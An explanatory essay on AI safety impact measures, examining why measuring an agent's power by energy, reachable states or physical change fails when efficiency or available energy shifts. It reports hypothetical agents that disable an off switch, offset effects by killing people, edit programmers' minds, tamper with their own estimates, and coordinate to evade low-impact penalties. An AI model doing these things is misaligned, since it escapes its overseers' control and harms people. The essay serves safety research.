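# Measuring an agent's power by energy or resources, and why the measures fail when efficiency or available energy changes

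## Why anyone measures an agent's power, and a machine for testing the measures

In research on AI safety, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and its power is its ability to bring about a range of outcomes. A chess program has almost no power because its moves change only the board, while a program with a bank account, a workshop and people who follow its instructions has a good deal. Some proposals for safe AI require measuring this power, either so that people can notice when it grows or so that the agent is penalized when it does. One family of proposals uses a physical measure, such as the energy an agent can spend or, in a related version, the amount of physical change it makes. Doing anything uses energy, so such a measure should give at least a rough idea of how much the agent could bring about.

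Energy is an attractive measure of an agent's power because it has units, meters for it are cheap, and every agent needs it. But how much an agent can do with a unit of energy depends on its machinery, and machinery improves. An agent can also lose energy through no action of its own, such as when energy leaks away or a storm brings down the power line.

### An agent with the wrong goal

A designer usually specifies an agent's goal as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and these rules are often wrong. According to *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent that optimises a wrong reward function can change its environment in large, undesirable and perhaps irreversible ways. The standard toy example is an agent whose reward function counts paperclips and leaves out any effect on people.

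Power is useful for nearly every goal. Money, knowledge of the world and obedient helpers are as useful for making paperclips as for curing diseases, so an agent may gather them whatever its reward function is. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner developed this idea into the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which says that when the best plan for a badly chosen goal is catastrophic, the reason tends to be that gaining power serves the goal. If the conjecture is right, a designer who cannot get the goal right can still work on the agent's incentive to gain power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), examines whether people can build capable agents that have limited impact and do not seek power on their own account, without fully solving the problem of aligning AI with human interests.

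The conjecture rests more on intuition than proof, and it covers only harm on an existential scale, which is what Turner means by "catastrophe". One reader of his work described a health assistant whose score is highest when the patient is dead, because a dead patient cannot fall ill. Killing the patient would gain the assistant no power and would probably lose it some, since people would then switch it off. Turner accepted that an agent might do this. The case does not contradict the conjecture, but even a perfect measure of power would not detect such a killing.

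The usual tool for removing the incentive is an impact penalty, an amount subtracted from the agent's reward for changing the world, or its own power, too much. In the version that concerns power, the agent picks the plan with the highest value of

reward − λ × (gain in power),

where λ (lambda) is a number the designer chooses to set how harsh the penalty is. The gain needs a baseline, a situation to compare with, such as what would have happened had the agent done nothing.

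Suppose the paperclip agent has two plans. Building a factory earns a reward of 100 and raises its power by 50. Tuning the machine it already owns earns 20 and raises its power by 2. With λ at 1, the factory scores 50 and tuning scores 18, so the agent builds the factory. With λ at 2, the scores are 0 and 16, so the agent tunes its machine. The penalty therefore still allows the agent to gain power if the task reward is large enough to outweigh it.

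All of this assumes that someone can fill in the second term. If the measure of power comes out too low, the agent is penalised too little for gaining power. If it comes out too high, the agent does nothing useful, and the penalty applies equally to well-meaning and dangerous agents. Turner's example shows how easily the measure could come out too low. He expects a power-penalised paperclip agent to make narrow improvements in the efficiency of paperclip production instead of building lots of factories and copying itself. But if a designer measured power by energy, the measure might not change at all when production became more efficient, whether the improvement was narrow or enormous.

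### Where the pebble machine comes from

Turner gave that illustration in a short February 2020 post on the concepts behind his own method, attainable utility preservation, which looks at how well an agent could do at various goals. He wrote that earlier impact measures were designed either to minimise physical change to some aspect of the world or to maintain the ability to reach many world states. He doubted that either aim was the right one, even if someone formalised it perfectly. An agent under such a measure is still looking for a way to gain power over people, and the designer can only hope that the measure happens to penalise every such way.

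A world state is a full description of how things are at one moment, at a chosen level of detail. For a tray of pebbles, one description might include only how many are black, while another might include which ones are black. A reachable state is a world state the agent could bring about from its current state.

Pattern, a user of the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), replied to Turner's post with a numbered list, which appears in *All of Pattern's Comments + Replies*. One item connects the second kind of measure, the one about keeping states within reach, to energy. If energy is limited, using some of it limits which states anyone can still reach. Pattern imagined a machine that uses a lot of energy to turn all pebbles into something else, such as obsidian or precious stones. Using energy on other things then limits how many more times the machine can run.

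Pattern then doubted that this gives a usable number, because random factors may change the amount of energy and the machine may become more efficient. Turner replied to other items on the list but didn't discuss the machine.

Measuring energy can address two opposite worries. Someone who wants to keep options open will object when the energy falls, because some states are no longer reachable, while someone who fears a power-seeking agent will object when the agent's own energy rises. Pattern's example concerns a fall, but the arithmetic is the same in both directions, so a measure that misjudges the value of two lost units will also misjudge the value of two gained units.

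### What counts as energy

In Pattern's example the world goes from containing 101 units of energy to containing 99. This cannot literally happen, because a running machine turns electrical or chemical energy into heat without changing the total. Only the free energy falls, which is the energy that can still do work. The oceans hold a vast quantity of heat, but almost none of it can be used for work. An engine running between surface water at 25 °C and deep water at 5 °C can convert into work at most about 7 per cent of the heat it absorbs, and without colder water it could convert none.

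The energy budget, written E, is therefore the usable energy available to the agent, in arbitrary units. It excludes fuel the agent cannot reach. Pattern noted that a proper version would have to account for distance and for regions of space that nobody can enter. E also depends partly on equipment, since uranium adds nothing to the budget of an agent without a reactor. A better solar cell lets the agent do more by raising E. A better pebble machine lets it do more with the same E, so measuring energy alone misses that improvement.

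Physicists also use the word "power" for energy per second, so "wattage" is the safer name for that quantity. A 100-watt lamp burning for one hour and a 10-watt lamp burning for ten hours use the same energy at different wattages. Given enough time, an agent with a low-wattage supply and a good battery can run the pebble machine as many times as one with a high-wattage supply. The distinction between energy and wattage matters for Pattern's question, elsewhere in the comment, about an agent that redirects a river with dams or new channels. A dam supplies a certain amount of energy per second for as long as the river runs. To enter it in an energy budget, the designer has to choose how many years of flow to count, because physics doesn't determine that number.

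### The arithmetic of 101 and 99

Let c be the cost per use, the energy the machine needs to run once. The number of uses, n, is then

n = E / c, rounded down,

because the machine does not do part of a job for part of the price. Pattern mentions costs of 100 units and 10 units, and then a future machine that costs 1.

| Cost per use (c) | Uses at E = 101 | Uses at E = 99 | Uses lost | Share of uses lost |
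|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 | all |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 | one in ten |
| 1 | 101 | 99 | 2 | about 2 per cent |

The energy spent is 2 units in every row. In the first row, those 2 units determine whether the agent can transform every pebble or none. In the last row, more uses are lost, but hardly anyone would notice because 99 remain. Which row shows the biggest loss depends on whether one counts the uses lost or measures them as a share of the uses available before.

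The result in the example also depends on the starting budget. When each run of the machine takes 100 units, a fall from 101 to 99 removes the agent's only use, while a fall from 199 to 101 removes none, even though it is nearly fifty times as large. In general, if each run takes c units, spending s units removes s/c uses, rounded up or down depending on how much was left over beforehand. With whole-number budgets and runs that take 100 units, spending 2 units removes a use from only two starting budgets in every hundred (100 and 101, 200 and 201, and so on). When runs take 10 units, it removes a use from two in every ten, and when they take 1 unit, the agent always loses exactly two uses.

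A designer could accept the rounding, because real agents have many machines that need different amounts, and with enough of them the count would change almost smoothly. Averaging over many machines doesn't help when they all become more efficient. Suppose an agent has 150 units and a machine that takes 100 units per use, so it can use the machine once. If it spends 2 units on something else, it has 148 and can still use the machine once, so by this count it has lost nothing. Then somebody improves the machine until each use takes 1 unit. The agent now has 148 uses instead of 150. The spending lost it two uses, but nobody could have worked that out at the time without knowing how much the machine would later need.

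### Five pebbles

Counting states is awkward with Pattern's machine because the number of uses does not translate neatly into a number of outcomes. The machine converts every pebble at once, and presumably it could run again to turn the obsidian into something else. A smaller variant, made up for illustration and not taken from Pattern's comment, makes the counting easier. Five pebbles sit on a tray, and each use of the machine permanently turns one pebble, chosen by the agent, into obsidian. The agent has 30 units of energy, and each use takes 10.

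That gives n = 3, so the agent can leave the tray as it is or convert one, two or three pebbles. The number of pebbles in the tray is also a limit. With 80 units, the agent would have enough energy for eight uses, but it would run out of pebbles after five.

Two changes to this set-up correspond to Pattern's two doubts, and any measure of power by energy or resources has to handle both. In the first, the energy needed per use falls, say from 10 units to 6, while the budget stays at 30. The agent can now make five uses instead of three, enough to convert the whole tray. It has no more energy than before and has not yet touched a pebble, but a measure of its power should rise by an amount related to the two extra pebbles. If the agent caused the improvement itself, a penalty on gains in power should apply to it.

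In the second case, some of the energy disappears at random. The agent did not cause the loss and could not have predicted it exactly. Because 30 is an exact multiple of 10, losing one unit takes the agent from three uses to two, and so does losing ten. The agent can do less afterwards, so the measure should fall. Whether the agent should be penalised is a separate question. When Pattern asked about an agent that gains power unexpectedly, Turner replied that his method penalises only expected gains. Unexpected losses could be treated the same way, but that requires a forecast of what the budget would have been without the agent's actions. Someone who has only the meter, and sees it go from 30 to 29, cannot tell whether the battery is faulty or the agent has secretly spent a unit.

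## Counting the world states an energy budget can reach

A drop in an agent's energy from 30 units to 29 doesn't by itself show what the agent can no longer do. To find out, we have to list and count the world states the agent can reach with 30 units and with 29. The five-pebble tray, where each use takes 10 units, has few enough states to count by hand.

With 30 units, the agent can convert up to three pebbles. There is 1 way to convert none, 5 ways to convert one, 10 ways to convert two and 10 ways to convert three, so the agent can reach 1 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 26 arrangements. With 29 units, it can convert at most two pebbles and reach 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 arrangements.

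Counts like these grow very fast, so researchers usually take the logarithm to base 2 and give the result in bits. Each doubling of the count adds one bit, so 16 arrangements are 4 bits and 26 are 4.70 bits. Bits from separate machines also add. An agent with two such trays, each with its own 30 units, can reach 26 × 26 = 676 combined arrangements, or 9.40 bits. But on this scale, equal amounts of energy no longer add equal amounts of power. The first use of the machine adds 2.58 bits, while the third adds only 0.70.

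The count also depends on how detailed the description of the world is. If the description records only how many pebbles are obsidian, the agent can reach four states with 30 units and three with 29. If the agent could choose between two shades of obsidian for each pebble, and the description recorded the shade, the 26 arrangements would become 131. A count therefore means little until the measurer has fixed a description, and two agents' counts are comparable only if they use the same description.

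### End states, leftover energy and histories

Pattern's original machine, which converts all the pebbles at once, raises a different problem. Suppose it can turn them into obsidian, jade or quartz, and can later change one of these into another but never back into plain pebbles. With one use, the agent can end up with any of the three materials or leave the pebbles as they are, which makes four possible end states. Further uses add no new end states, so an agent with ten uses left gets the same score as an agent with one.

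Most people would say that the agent with ten uses can do more, since it can change its mind nine times. The measurer can give it credit for this by treating the leftover energy as part of the state, so that jade with 91 units left differs from jade with 1 unit left. Another way is to count histories, meaning the sequences of materials the pebbles could pass through. For Pattern's two budgets, at 10 units per use, the counts are:

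| What the measurer counts | 101 units (10 uses) | 99 units (9 uses) |
|---|---|---|
| Material at the end | 4 (2 bits) | 4 (2 bits) |
| Material and leftover energy | 31 (4.95 bits) | 28 (4.81 bits) |
| Histories | 3,070 (11.58 bits) | 1,534 (10.58 bits) |

Losing one use therefore lowers the agent's measured power by zero, about 0.15 bits or one bit, depending on what we count. We can't choose between these counts by arithmetic alone. Counting end states suits a measurer who cares only about the final result, while counting histories suits one who cares about what happens along the way, such as a shopkeeper who wants a different stone in the window each week.

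Including leftover energy in the world state partly counts the agent's energy again. Suppose the agent with the five-pebble tray can also waste energy one unit at a time. Its 26 arrangements become 256 combinations of tray arrangement and battery level. Nearly all of the increase comes from the agent's ability to drain its own battery, which hardly anyone would call power.

### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a more general version of the count, which they called empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the standard survey. The idea is to treat the agent's actions as a message and the later reading of its sensors as what arrives at the other end. Empowerment is the most information the actions could carry, which engineers call the capacity of a channel:

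empowerment = maximum over p(a) of [ H(S) − H(S|A) ]

Here A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S is the later sensor reading, and p(a) is the probability of each action. H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. H(S) is the uncertainty about the reading before the action is known, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The maximum over p(a) serves only to score the situation, and the agent need not choose actions with the probabilities that achieve it.

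In a deterministic world every action has exactly one result, so H(S|A) is zero and only H(S) remains. H(S) is largest when all the reachable readings are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of their number. An agent with 30 units, three steps to act and a camera over the tray has an empowerment of 4.70 bits, which matches the hand count. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses the same rule, log₂ N bits for N distinguishable states, and then relates empowerment to energy use.

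The two measures differ when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose the machine randomly picks which pebbles change. All 26 arrangements can still occur, but the agent controls only how many pebbles change, from none to three, so its empowerment is 2 bits. Empowerment seems the better measure here, because an agent that cannot choose between two outcomes has no power over which of them happens.

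Empowerment also depends on the agent's sensors. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) points out that a robot can't perceive its own pushing of a box if its sensors can't capture where the box is. The pushing then adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of what to count explicit by using a mathematical "sensor" to select parts of the state. Because a robot can do a lot of damage with a box it can't sense, a safety designer should probably make that selection for the agent and include whatever people care about.

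The number of states an agent can reach also depends on how much time it has. Salge and colleagues describe a maze in which an agent can step in four directions or stand still, so n steps allow 5ⁿ action sequences. Its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of squares it could end on. If the pebble agent gets only one step, it can reach six arrangements whether it holds 10 units of energy or 30, because it has no time to use the extra energy.

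Which of two agents has more power can depend on the time horizon. A commenter asked Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI who ran experiments on agents' power in small mazes, whether defining power as open options makes a baby more powerful than an adult, since every decision in life closes something off. Harris thought the reasoning was right. It holds for a count over a whole lifetime, but the adult can bring about far more over the next hour.

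Empowerment can also be measured over histories. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) measures the information that actions carry into the whole path of states. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths. The 30-unit agent with three steps can reach 26 end arrangements by 136 paths, which gives 7.09 bits. There are more paths than arrangements because paths also differ in the order of the conversions and the pauses between them.

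### Relative reachability

A count can stay the same while the things being counted change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. Some states become unreachable and others become reachable, so its empowerment could come out the same, and a penalty on lost empowerment would miss the swap. Their own measure goes through the states one at a time and compares the agent's present situation, s, with a baseline, s′:

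d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × sum over all states x of max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

|S| is the number of states. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s, which is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it never can. A discount can lower R for states that take many steps to reach. The result is the average loss of reachability across all states.

The five-pebble tray has 32 possible arrangements. The baseline is the agent doing nothing, which leaves it with 30 units and 26 arrangements within reach. Choosing a baseline is much harder when energy also disappears by chance. If the agent converts one pebble, it has 20 units left and can reach only the 11 arrangements that include that pebble and at most two others. It has lost 15 arrangements out of the 32 possible, so d is 0.47. If it burns the same 10 units on something else, it loses 10 arrangements and d is 0.31. An energy meter would show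 the same reading in both cases, but converting the pebble also rules out every arrangement in which that pebble stays plain.

The "max" in the formula sets any gain to zero. If the agent secretly acquires another 20 units, enough to reach all 32 arrangements, d is still 0. As written, relative reachability penalises an agent for closing off options but not for gaining power. A designer worried about power-seeking would have to use the absolute difference, which counts gains as well as losses.

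Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices on gridworlds, small boards on which a simulated agent learns by trial and error. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, tried eight penalty strengths and kept the best one. On the Box board, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take a short route by pushing the box into a corner, where it can't be moved out again, or a slightly longer route by pushing it to the right, where the agent can still move it back.

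The stricter penalty used for comparison, 1 − R(s; s′), depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. On the Box board it can never return exactly, because even after moving the box back from the right, the agent ends up on the other side of it. The strict penalty was therefore 1 for both routes, and the agent took the short one whatever the baseline. With relative reachability the agent took the longer route, because the short one leaves the box stuck in a corner, which makes more states unreachable.

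Tests on the other boards showed problems that relative reachability doesn't solve by itself. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry person from eating it. On a board with an off switch, the baseline was a world in which the agent had done nothing. There, penalising only losses led the agent to disable the switch. Penalising gains as well stopped this, though the authors warn that it can also hinder useful changes.

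These boards are tiny, and the exact calculation requires knowing the reachability between every pair of states. Five pebbles give 32 arrangements and 1,024 ordered pairs, while thirty give more than a billion arrangements and about 10¹⁸ pairs. The paper suggests using a set of representative states, but someone has to decide which states are representative.

### Why nothing is reversible once energy counts

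If the description of the world includes usable energy, the strict test gives almost every action the maximum score of 1, so switching on a lamp scores the same as burning down a forest. This is because almost every action turns some usable energy into heat, which the agent can't fully undo afterwards. It can recharge its battery from the mains, but a power station burns fuel to supply the electricity. If the description is wide enough to include that fuel, the agent can't restore the starting state.

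When every action gets the same penalty, the agent either does nothing or picks whatever gets the most reward, because the penalty gives it no reason to choose a mild plan over a destructive one. Often the penalty gives the agent no reason to do nothing either, because any computer that is switched on uses energy while it waits. The penalty measured against the starting state is then 1 whatever the agent does, so it has no influence. Something similar happened on the sushi board, where the starting state was always unreachable, so the strict penalty had no more effect than no penalty.

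Relative reachability does give a graded answer, but the grade depends heavily on how the measurer describes the energy. Suppose the agent burns one of its 30 units. If the measurer lists only the 32 tray arrangements, the agent can no longer reach 10 of them, and d is 0.31. If the list instead includes every combination of tray arrangement and battery level, in whole units from 0 to 30, the agent can no longer reach 26 of the 992 entries, and d is 0.026, about a twelfth as much. I see nothing in the formula that favours either list.

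### Resources that make actions available

Counting reachable states doesn't explain why an agent would want to reach more of them. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) offers an explanation in which resources give the agent more actions to choose from. Its model universe consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its pool of resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has sent there. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores only the final state, adding up a value for each region, and picks the best plan it can carry out.

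Extra resources never make such an agent worse off, because it can leave them unused. The main theorem says that every optimal plan includes harvesting a region whose condition the agent doesn't care about, if harvesting yields at least as many resources as it uses and the resources gained allow a better plan than any available without them. A further theorem extends this to an agent that cares about the region a little, provided it gains more elsewhere than it loses there.

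Suppose the pebble agent wants as much obsidian as possible and a nearby shed holds 20 units of energy. The agent can convert three pebbles with its own 30 units and all five if it adds the shed's energy, so every optimal plan includes taking that energy. If the shed holds only 5 units, the agent can still convert only three pebbles, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to take them. An agent that wants just one pebble converted also has no reason to take the 20 units, even though they would raise the number of arrangements it can reach from 26 to 32. The theorem shows when a given goal makes resources worth taking, but it doesn't establish an exchange rate between units of energy and power.

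Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model allows non-physical resources such as technology, since a technique can make new actions available just as fuel can. A better pebble machine would therefore count as one of the agent's resources, alongside its energy.

A toy world made of bits illustrates the model. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently turns it into disorder and yields one unit of energy, or it can spend a unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with enough 0s to be worth flipping, every optimal plan burns all or all but one of the bits in a region the agent doesn't care about.

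In the same toy world, the number of states an agent can reach falls as it spends its resources. An agent that starts with two bits, both 0, and no stored energy can reach six configurations. After it burns one bit, it can reach three, and after it uses the energy to flip the other bit to 1, it can reach two. By then it has achieved its goal as well as it could, but it has hardly any options left. If a penalty were based only on the agent's power at the end of the plan, the agent would seem nearly powerless, so its power has to be measured while it still holds the resources.

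The paper describes its model as simple. The agent always finds the best plan, which no real system can do, and it is not part of the world it acts on. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds that such specific rules about regions and resources give only limited support to claims about agents in general.

### Whether every state should count the same

Tarsney also offers a way to compare power without counting. An agent is at least as powerful in one situation as in another if it can bring about in the first everything it could bring about in the second. Tarsney works with probabilities of outcomes, but plain lists of outcomes are enough for the pebble example. By this test, 30 units give more power than 20, because the 26 arrangements reachable with 30 units include all 16 reachable with 20.

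Many pairs of situations have no ranking. An agent that has converted one pebble and has 20 units left can reach 11 arrangements. An agent that has converted none and has 10 units can reach six. Counting ranks the first agent higher, but only the second can still leave the tray in its original state. Tarsney proves that some pairs remain unranked under any definition on which agents with most goals would have reason to pursue power.

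Counting fills the gaps by treating all outcomes alike, which is reasonable when nobody knows the agent's goal. If every outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent wants, a set of 11 is more likely to include it than a set of six. But the count depends on how outcomes are described. Recording the shade of the obsidian multiplies the states in which pebbles have changed and leaves the untouched tray as a single state. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) measures people's power by the goals they can achieve. Heitzig and Potham decided against treating each single state as a goal, partly because the resulting measure would behave badly when someone refines the model of the world.

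Irrelevant details can also dominate the count. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant trying to maximise a person's empowerment can prefer a control panel with enormous influence over things irrelevant to every goal the person might have to one that would let the person achieve all of those goals. A penalty based on the same count could be just as misplaced, penalising control over shades of obsidian heavily and control over a power station lightly.

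Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. Suppose one of the five pebbles is a fossil. Without weights, converting the fossil and converting an ordinary pebble both score 0.47. If only the 16 arrangements with an intact fossil count, converting the fossil scores 0.94 and converting an ordinary pebble scores 0.50. These scores are much closer to what the fossil's owner would want. But somebody had to tell the measurer about the fossil, and the measurer was using power because designers tend to leave such things out.

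## Measuring physical change, with energy spent as a stand-in

The second kind of measure compares the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. It measures what the agent has already changed, whereas counting reachable states measures what the agent could do next. An agent that sits still with a full battery scores zero, so strictly speaking this measures impact, not power. Designers use it against power-seeking because an agent would probably have to change a lot to become very powerful, and penalizing change might stop it early.

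A penalty on all physical change is appealing because nobody has to list what matters. It protects a fossil lying among pebbles even if nobody mentions the fossil, but it protects the fossil no more than it protects each pebble.

Arbital's *Low impact*, an article from a reference site on AI alignment, gives a general formula. The penalty is proportional to

expected value of ‖ (o | π₀) − (o | πₖ) ‖

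where o is the outcome, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, πₖ is the plan under consideration, and the double bars stand for a distance between two outcomes. On the five-pebble tray, the distance could be the number of pebbles that differ. A plan that converts two pebbles then scores 2. If the machine is faulty and converts both pebbles half the time and none otherwise, the plan scores 1.

### When every action gets the same score

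A cruder version counts how many things the agent affects, however slightly. As Arbital points out, even twitching a thumb sends out gravitational ripples that will eventually move atoms on the far side of the galaxy very slightly. Since every action affects everything, every action gets the maximum penalty. As with the strict test of reversibility, the penalty doesn't change which plan the agent picks.

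Testing might not reveal this. At first, an agent with a crude model of the world predicts only a few effects of each action, so the penalty steers it towards plans with few side effects. Once it learns enough physics to predict that every action affects everything else, the penalty stops working, perhaps when the agent is too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

Under a graded distance, moving a thumb counts for little, because tiny movements add tiny amounts. But weather is chaotic, so tiny differences soon grow into large ones. Whatever the agent does, the air molecules will end up far from where they would otherwise have been, so steering a hurricane somewhere useful to the agent would add little to the distance.

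Suppose five coins lie on a shaking drum, and the agent's slightest movement changes how they finally land. Each coin then has an even chance of differing from how it would have landed, so the expected distance is 2.5 coins. If the agent instead stops the drum and lays all five coins heads up, each coin still has an even chance of differing from how it would have landed, and the expected distance is again 2.5. The agent is therefore penalized no more for taking complete control of the coins than for moving slightly near them.

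### Billions of rough questions

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare probabilities instead of outcomes. Their agent maximises

U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R is the penalty and μ sets its strength. They put a ceiling on u, so that no enormous success at the task can outweigh an enormous impact. Their baseline is a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To make that a real possibility, the designers could send the switch-on signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X means that the signal gets through, and ¬X means that it doesn't.

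They then describe the world by a very long list of rough facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same values count as the same world. They expect to need millions or billions of these variables, so that a clever agent can't gain much power without disturbing some of them. If V_w is the list of values in world w, one version of the penalty is

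R = maximum over w of | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |

This measure works well for the drum. When the agent sneezes, each of the 32 arrangements of coins still has a probability of 1/32, so R is 0. When it lays all the coins heads up, the probability of that arrangement rises from 1/32 to 1, and R is 0.97.

But the largest difference can be tiny even when the agent completely changes which arrangements are possible. Suppose the first coin was stuck tails up and the agent sticks it heads up, while the other four still land at random. None of the arrangements that were possible before is possible now, but each had a probability of only 1/16, so R is 0.06. With thirty random coins instead of four, R would be less than one in a billion. The problem would be far worse for a list of billions of variables, because hardly any single combination of values would have a noticeable probability.

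Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could work. Adding up all the differences would detect the stuck coin, but with a long enough list it would also detect almost everything else. If an action shifted the chance of heads by one in ten thousand for each of ten billion separate coins, the total would be very nearly at its maximum, which is the same problem we had with the twitching thumb.

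They also suggest measuring how hard it is to detect that the agent existed. If no record remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. The test gives an ideal observer random samples of data from, say, fifty years later and measures what share of the data the observer needs before the evidence favours one answer, that the agent existed or that it didn't, by more than ten to one. A small share means a large impact, so a designer would have to invert this number before using it as a penalty.

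The designer still has to choose which variables to measure, and choosing large, solid objects doesn't solve the problem. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this research, repeats an argument about an AI that has slightly unbalanced the Earth. Within a billion years, the planets will be far from where they would have been. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human is trivial by comparison. To avoid that result, the designer has to specify that people matter more than the positions of planets, but the measure was attractive because it seemed to make such judgements unnecessary.

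### Counting only foreseeable effects

The usual answer to chaos is to count only the effects that the agent can predict. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice, partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. They don't want this to count as high impact, since many small things could have swung the result. If the AI couldn't tell beforehand which breakfast favoured which candidate, each candidate's probability of winning is the same either way, so there is no penalty. An AI that knew, and chose apricots for that reason, would be penalised.

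Arbital objects that this seems to confuse the world with the agent's knowledge of it. For example, the agent might be allowed to release poisons as long as it didn't know who they would hurt.

Whether the measure detects a change depends on which variables it includes. Suppose a poison will kill 100 people in a city of a million. Each resident's chance of dying rises by only one in ten thousand, so comparing residents one by one shows almost no change, but the city's total deaths rise predictably by 100. The measure will nearly miss the poisoning unless that total is one of its variables.

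I find the part of the objection about the agent's incentives harder to answer. The less an agent can foresee, the smaller its penalty, so it has a reason to act through systems it can't predict and to avoid finding out what its plans will do. Armstrong and Levinstein admit to a related worry. The agent calculates R with its own probability estimates, and it might alter the part of itself that produces them. An agent committed to low impact would arguably make sure its later versions were too, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't find this fully reassuring.

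### Wanted effects and a frozen world

If an agent cures cancer, fewer people die each year than in the baseline, so the agent can reduce its penalty by killing enough people to restore the baseline death rate. Arbital calls such moves offsetting actions. The agent can also reduce its penalty by preventing other departures from the baseline. It might edit its programmers' minds so that they do whatever they would have done without it, or spread across galaxies to keep everything as close as possible to its expected state. It might also build a weather-control system so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather.

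Changing the baseline removes some of these incentives and creates others. Naiff and Goel go through three choices:

- If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to undo changes made by other people and by nature.
- If it is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to reverse its own past effects, even when people have since come to depend on them.
- If it is a world in which the agent does nothing from now on, both incentives weaken. But a self-driving car that does nothing on a bend will crash. The crash is then the baseline, and steering safely round the bend counts as the impact.

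They don't want to rule out offsetting altogether, because a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again.

Another approach is to exempt the effects of completing the task. Arbital's example is an AI told to paint all cars pink. People will notice that their cars are pink, and nobody wants the AI to prevent that. But if it used tiny self-replicating machines as paint, their further spread would also be a consequence of completing the task. Most people can easily tell which consequence is acceptable, but it is much harder to write a rule that separates the two without saying which effects are good.

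Armstrong and Levinstein try a narrower exemption that covers only the message the AI sends out. They compare worlds in which the same message went out with the AI on and with the AI off. The AI is then penalized for anything it changes other than through its message. The message can still be very dangerous.

They also describe a way to get a large effect out of two low-impact AIs, Alice and Bob. An asteroid is approaching, and a laser needs two coordinates to hit it. Alice calculates one and Bob calculates the other, and each AI's goal covers only worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the second coordinate, so supplying the first changes very little. In fact both AIs are running, so the laser gets both coordinates and hits the asteroid. This works only while neither AI can detect that the other is running.

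Two AIs can also defeat the penalty by accident. In a case that Arbital credits to Armstrong, each of two AIs is ready to take over the whole task if the other stops. Each one reasons that the task would get done without it, so its own impact is close to zero, even though the two together may change a great deal.

### Stars that nobody can reach

In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2019) argues that measuring physical change measures the wrong thing. He gives the example of jumbling up stars that no one will ever be able to reach, which changes the state of the universe enormously but makes no difference to anyone. He distinguishes how different the world is from how much the difference matters to somebody, and says that impact is the second. He also asks readers to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus, first while pretending not to know what anything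 is made of, then in their usual state of mind. He predicts that the bonus will feel equally important both times, which suggests that our sense of impact doesn't come from comparing detailed descriptions of the world.

Ricardo Meneghin disagreed in the comments on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*. He argued that an agent works with its own model rather than comparing full descriptions of the universe, and that a useful agent's model gives no weight to the air atoms it pushes aside. If people are important enough to the agent's plans that it might need to kill them, its model must give them a lot of weight, so he concluded that we get a useful impact measure without having to design one separately.

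This answers the objection about the thumb and the air molecules well, but it works less well for what people care about, because the agent's model contains what is useful for the agent's goal. An agent that wants obsidian may model five pebbles as identical and have no category for "fossil". It may model people in detail because they could switch it off, yet leave out most of what they would mind losing.

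Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, agreed with Turner and explained how a description could leave the stars out. A pile of money fifty steps away is within reach, whichever direction it lies in. A pile on the moon is out of reach, and moving it to Alpha Centauri wouldn't change the description, because we class both places as "unreachable". A distance measure built on such categories would score the jumbled stars at zero. But defining the categories requires knowing what people can reach, which brings back the problem of measuring power.

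A third commenter, riceissa, pointed out that comparing world states seems to make the calculation easier, because the AI doesn't need a detailed understanding of human values. This is true for a tray of pebbles, but for a planet the agent would have to forecast billions of variables with and without its own actions, and the designer would have to trust those forecasts.

### Using an energy meter instead

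A designer who can't calculate the distance between two futures could measure the energy the agent spends and penalise that instead. Moving and transforming things takes energy, so large changes should generally show up in the measurement. On the five-pebble tray, energy spent is ten times the distance, as long as each conversion takes 10 units and the agent does nothing else. Energy spent also seems to rank actions correctly when their impacts differ greatly. Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* calls making one paperclip fairly low impact because you can still do a lot with your remaining energy, whereas turning the planet into paperclips permanently uses up free energy.

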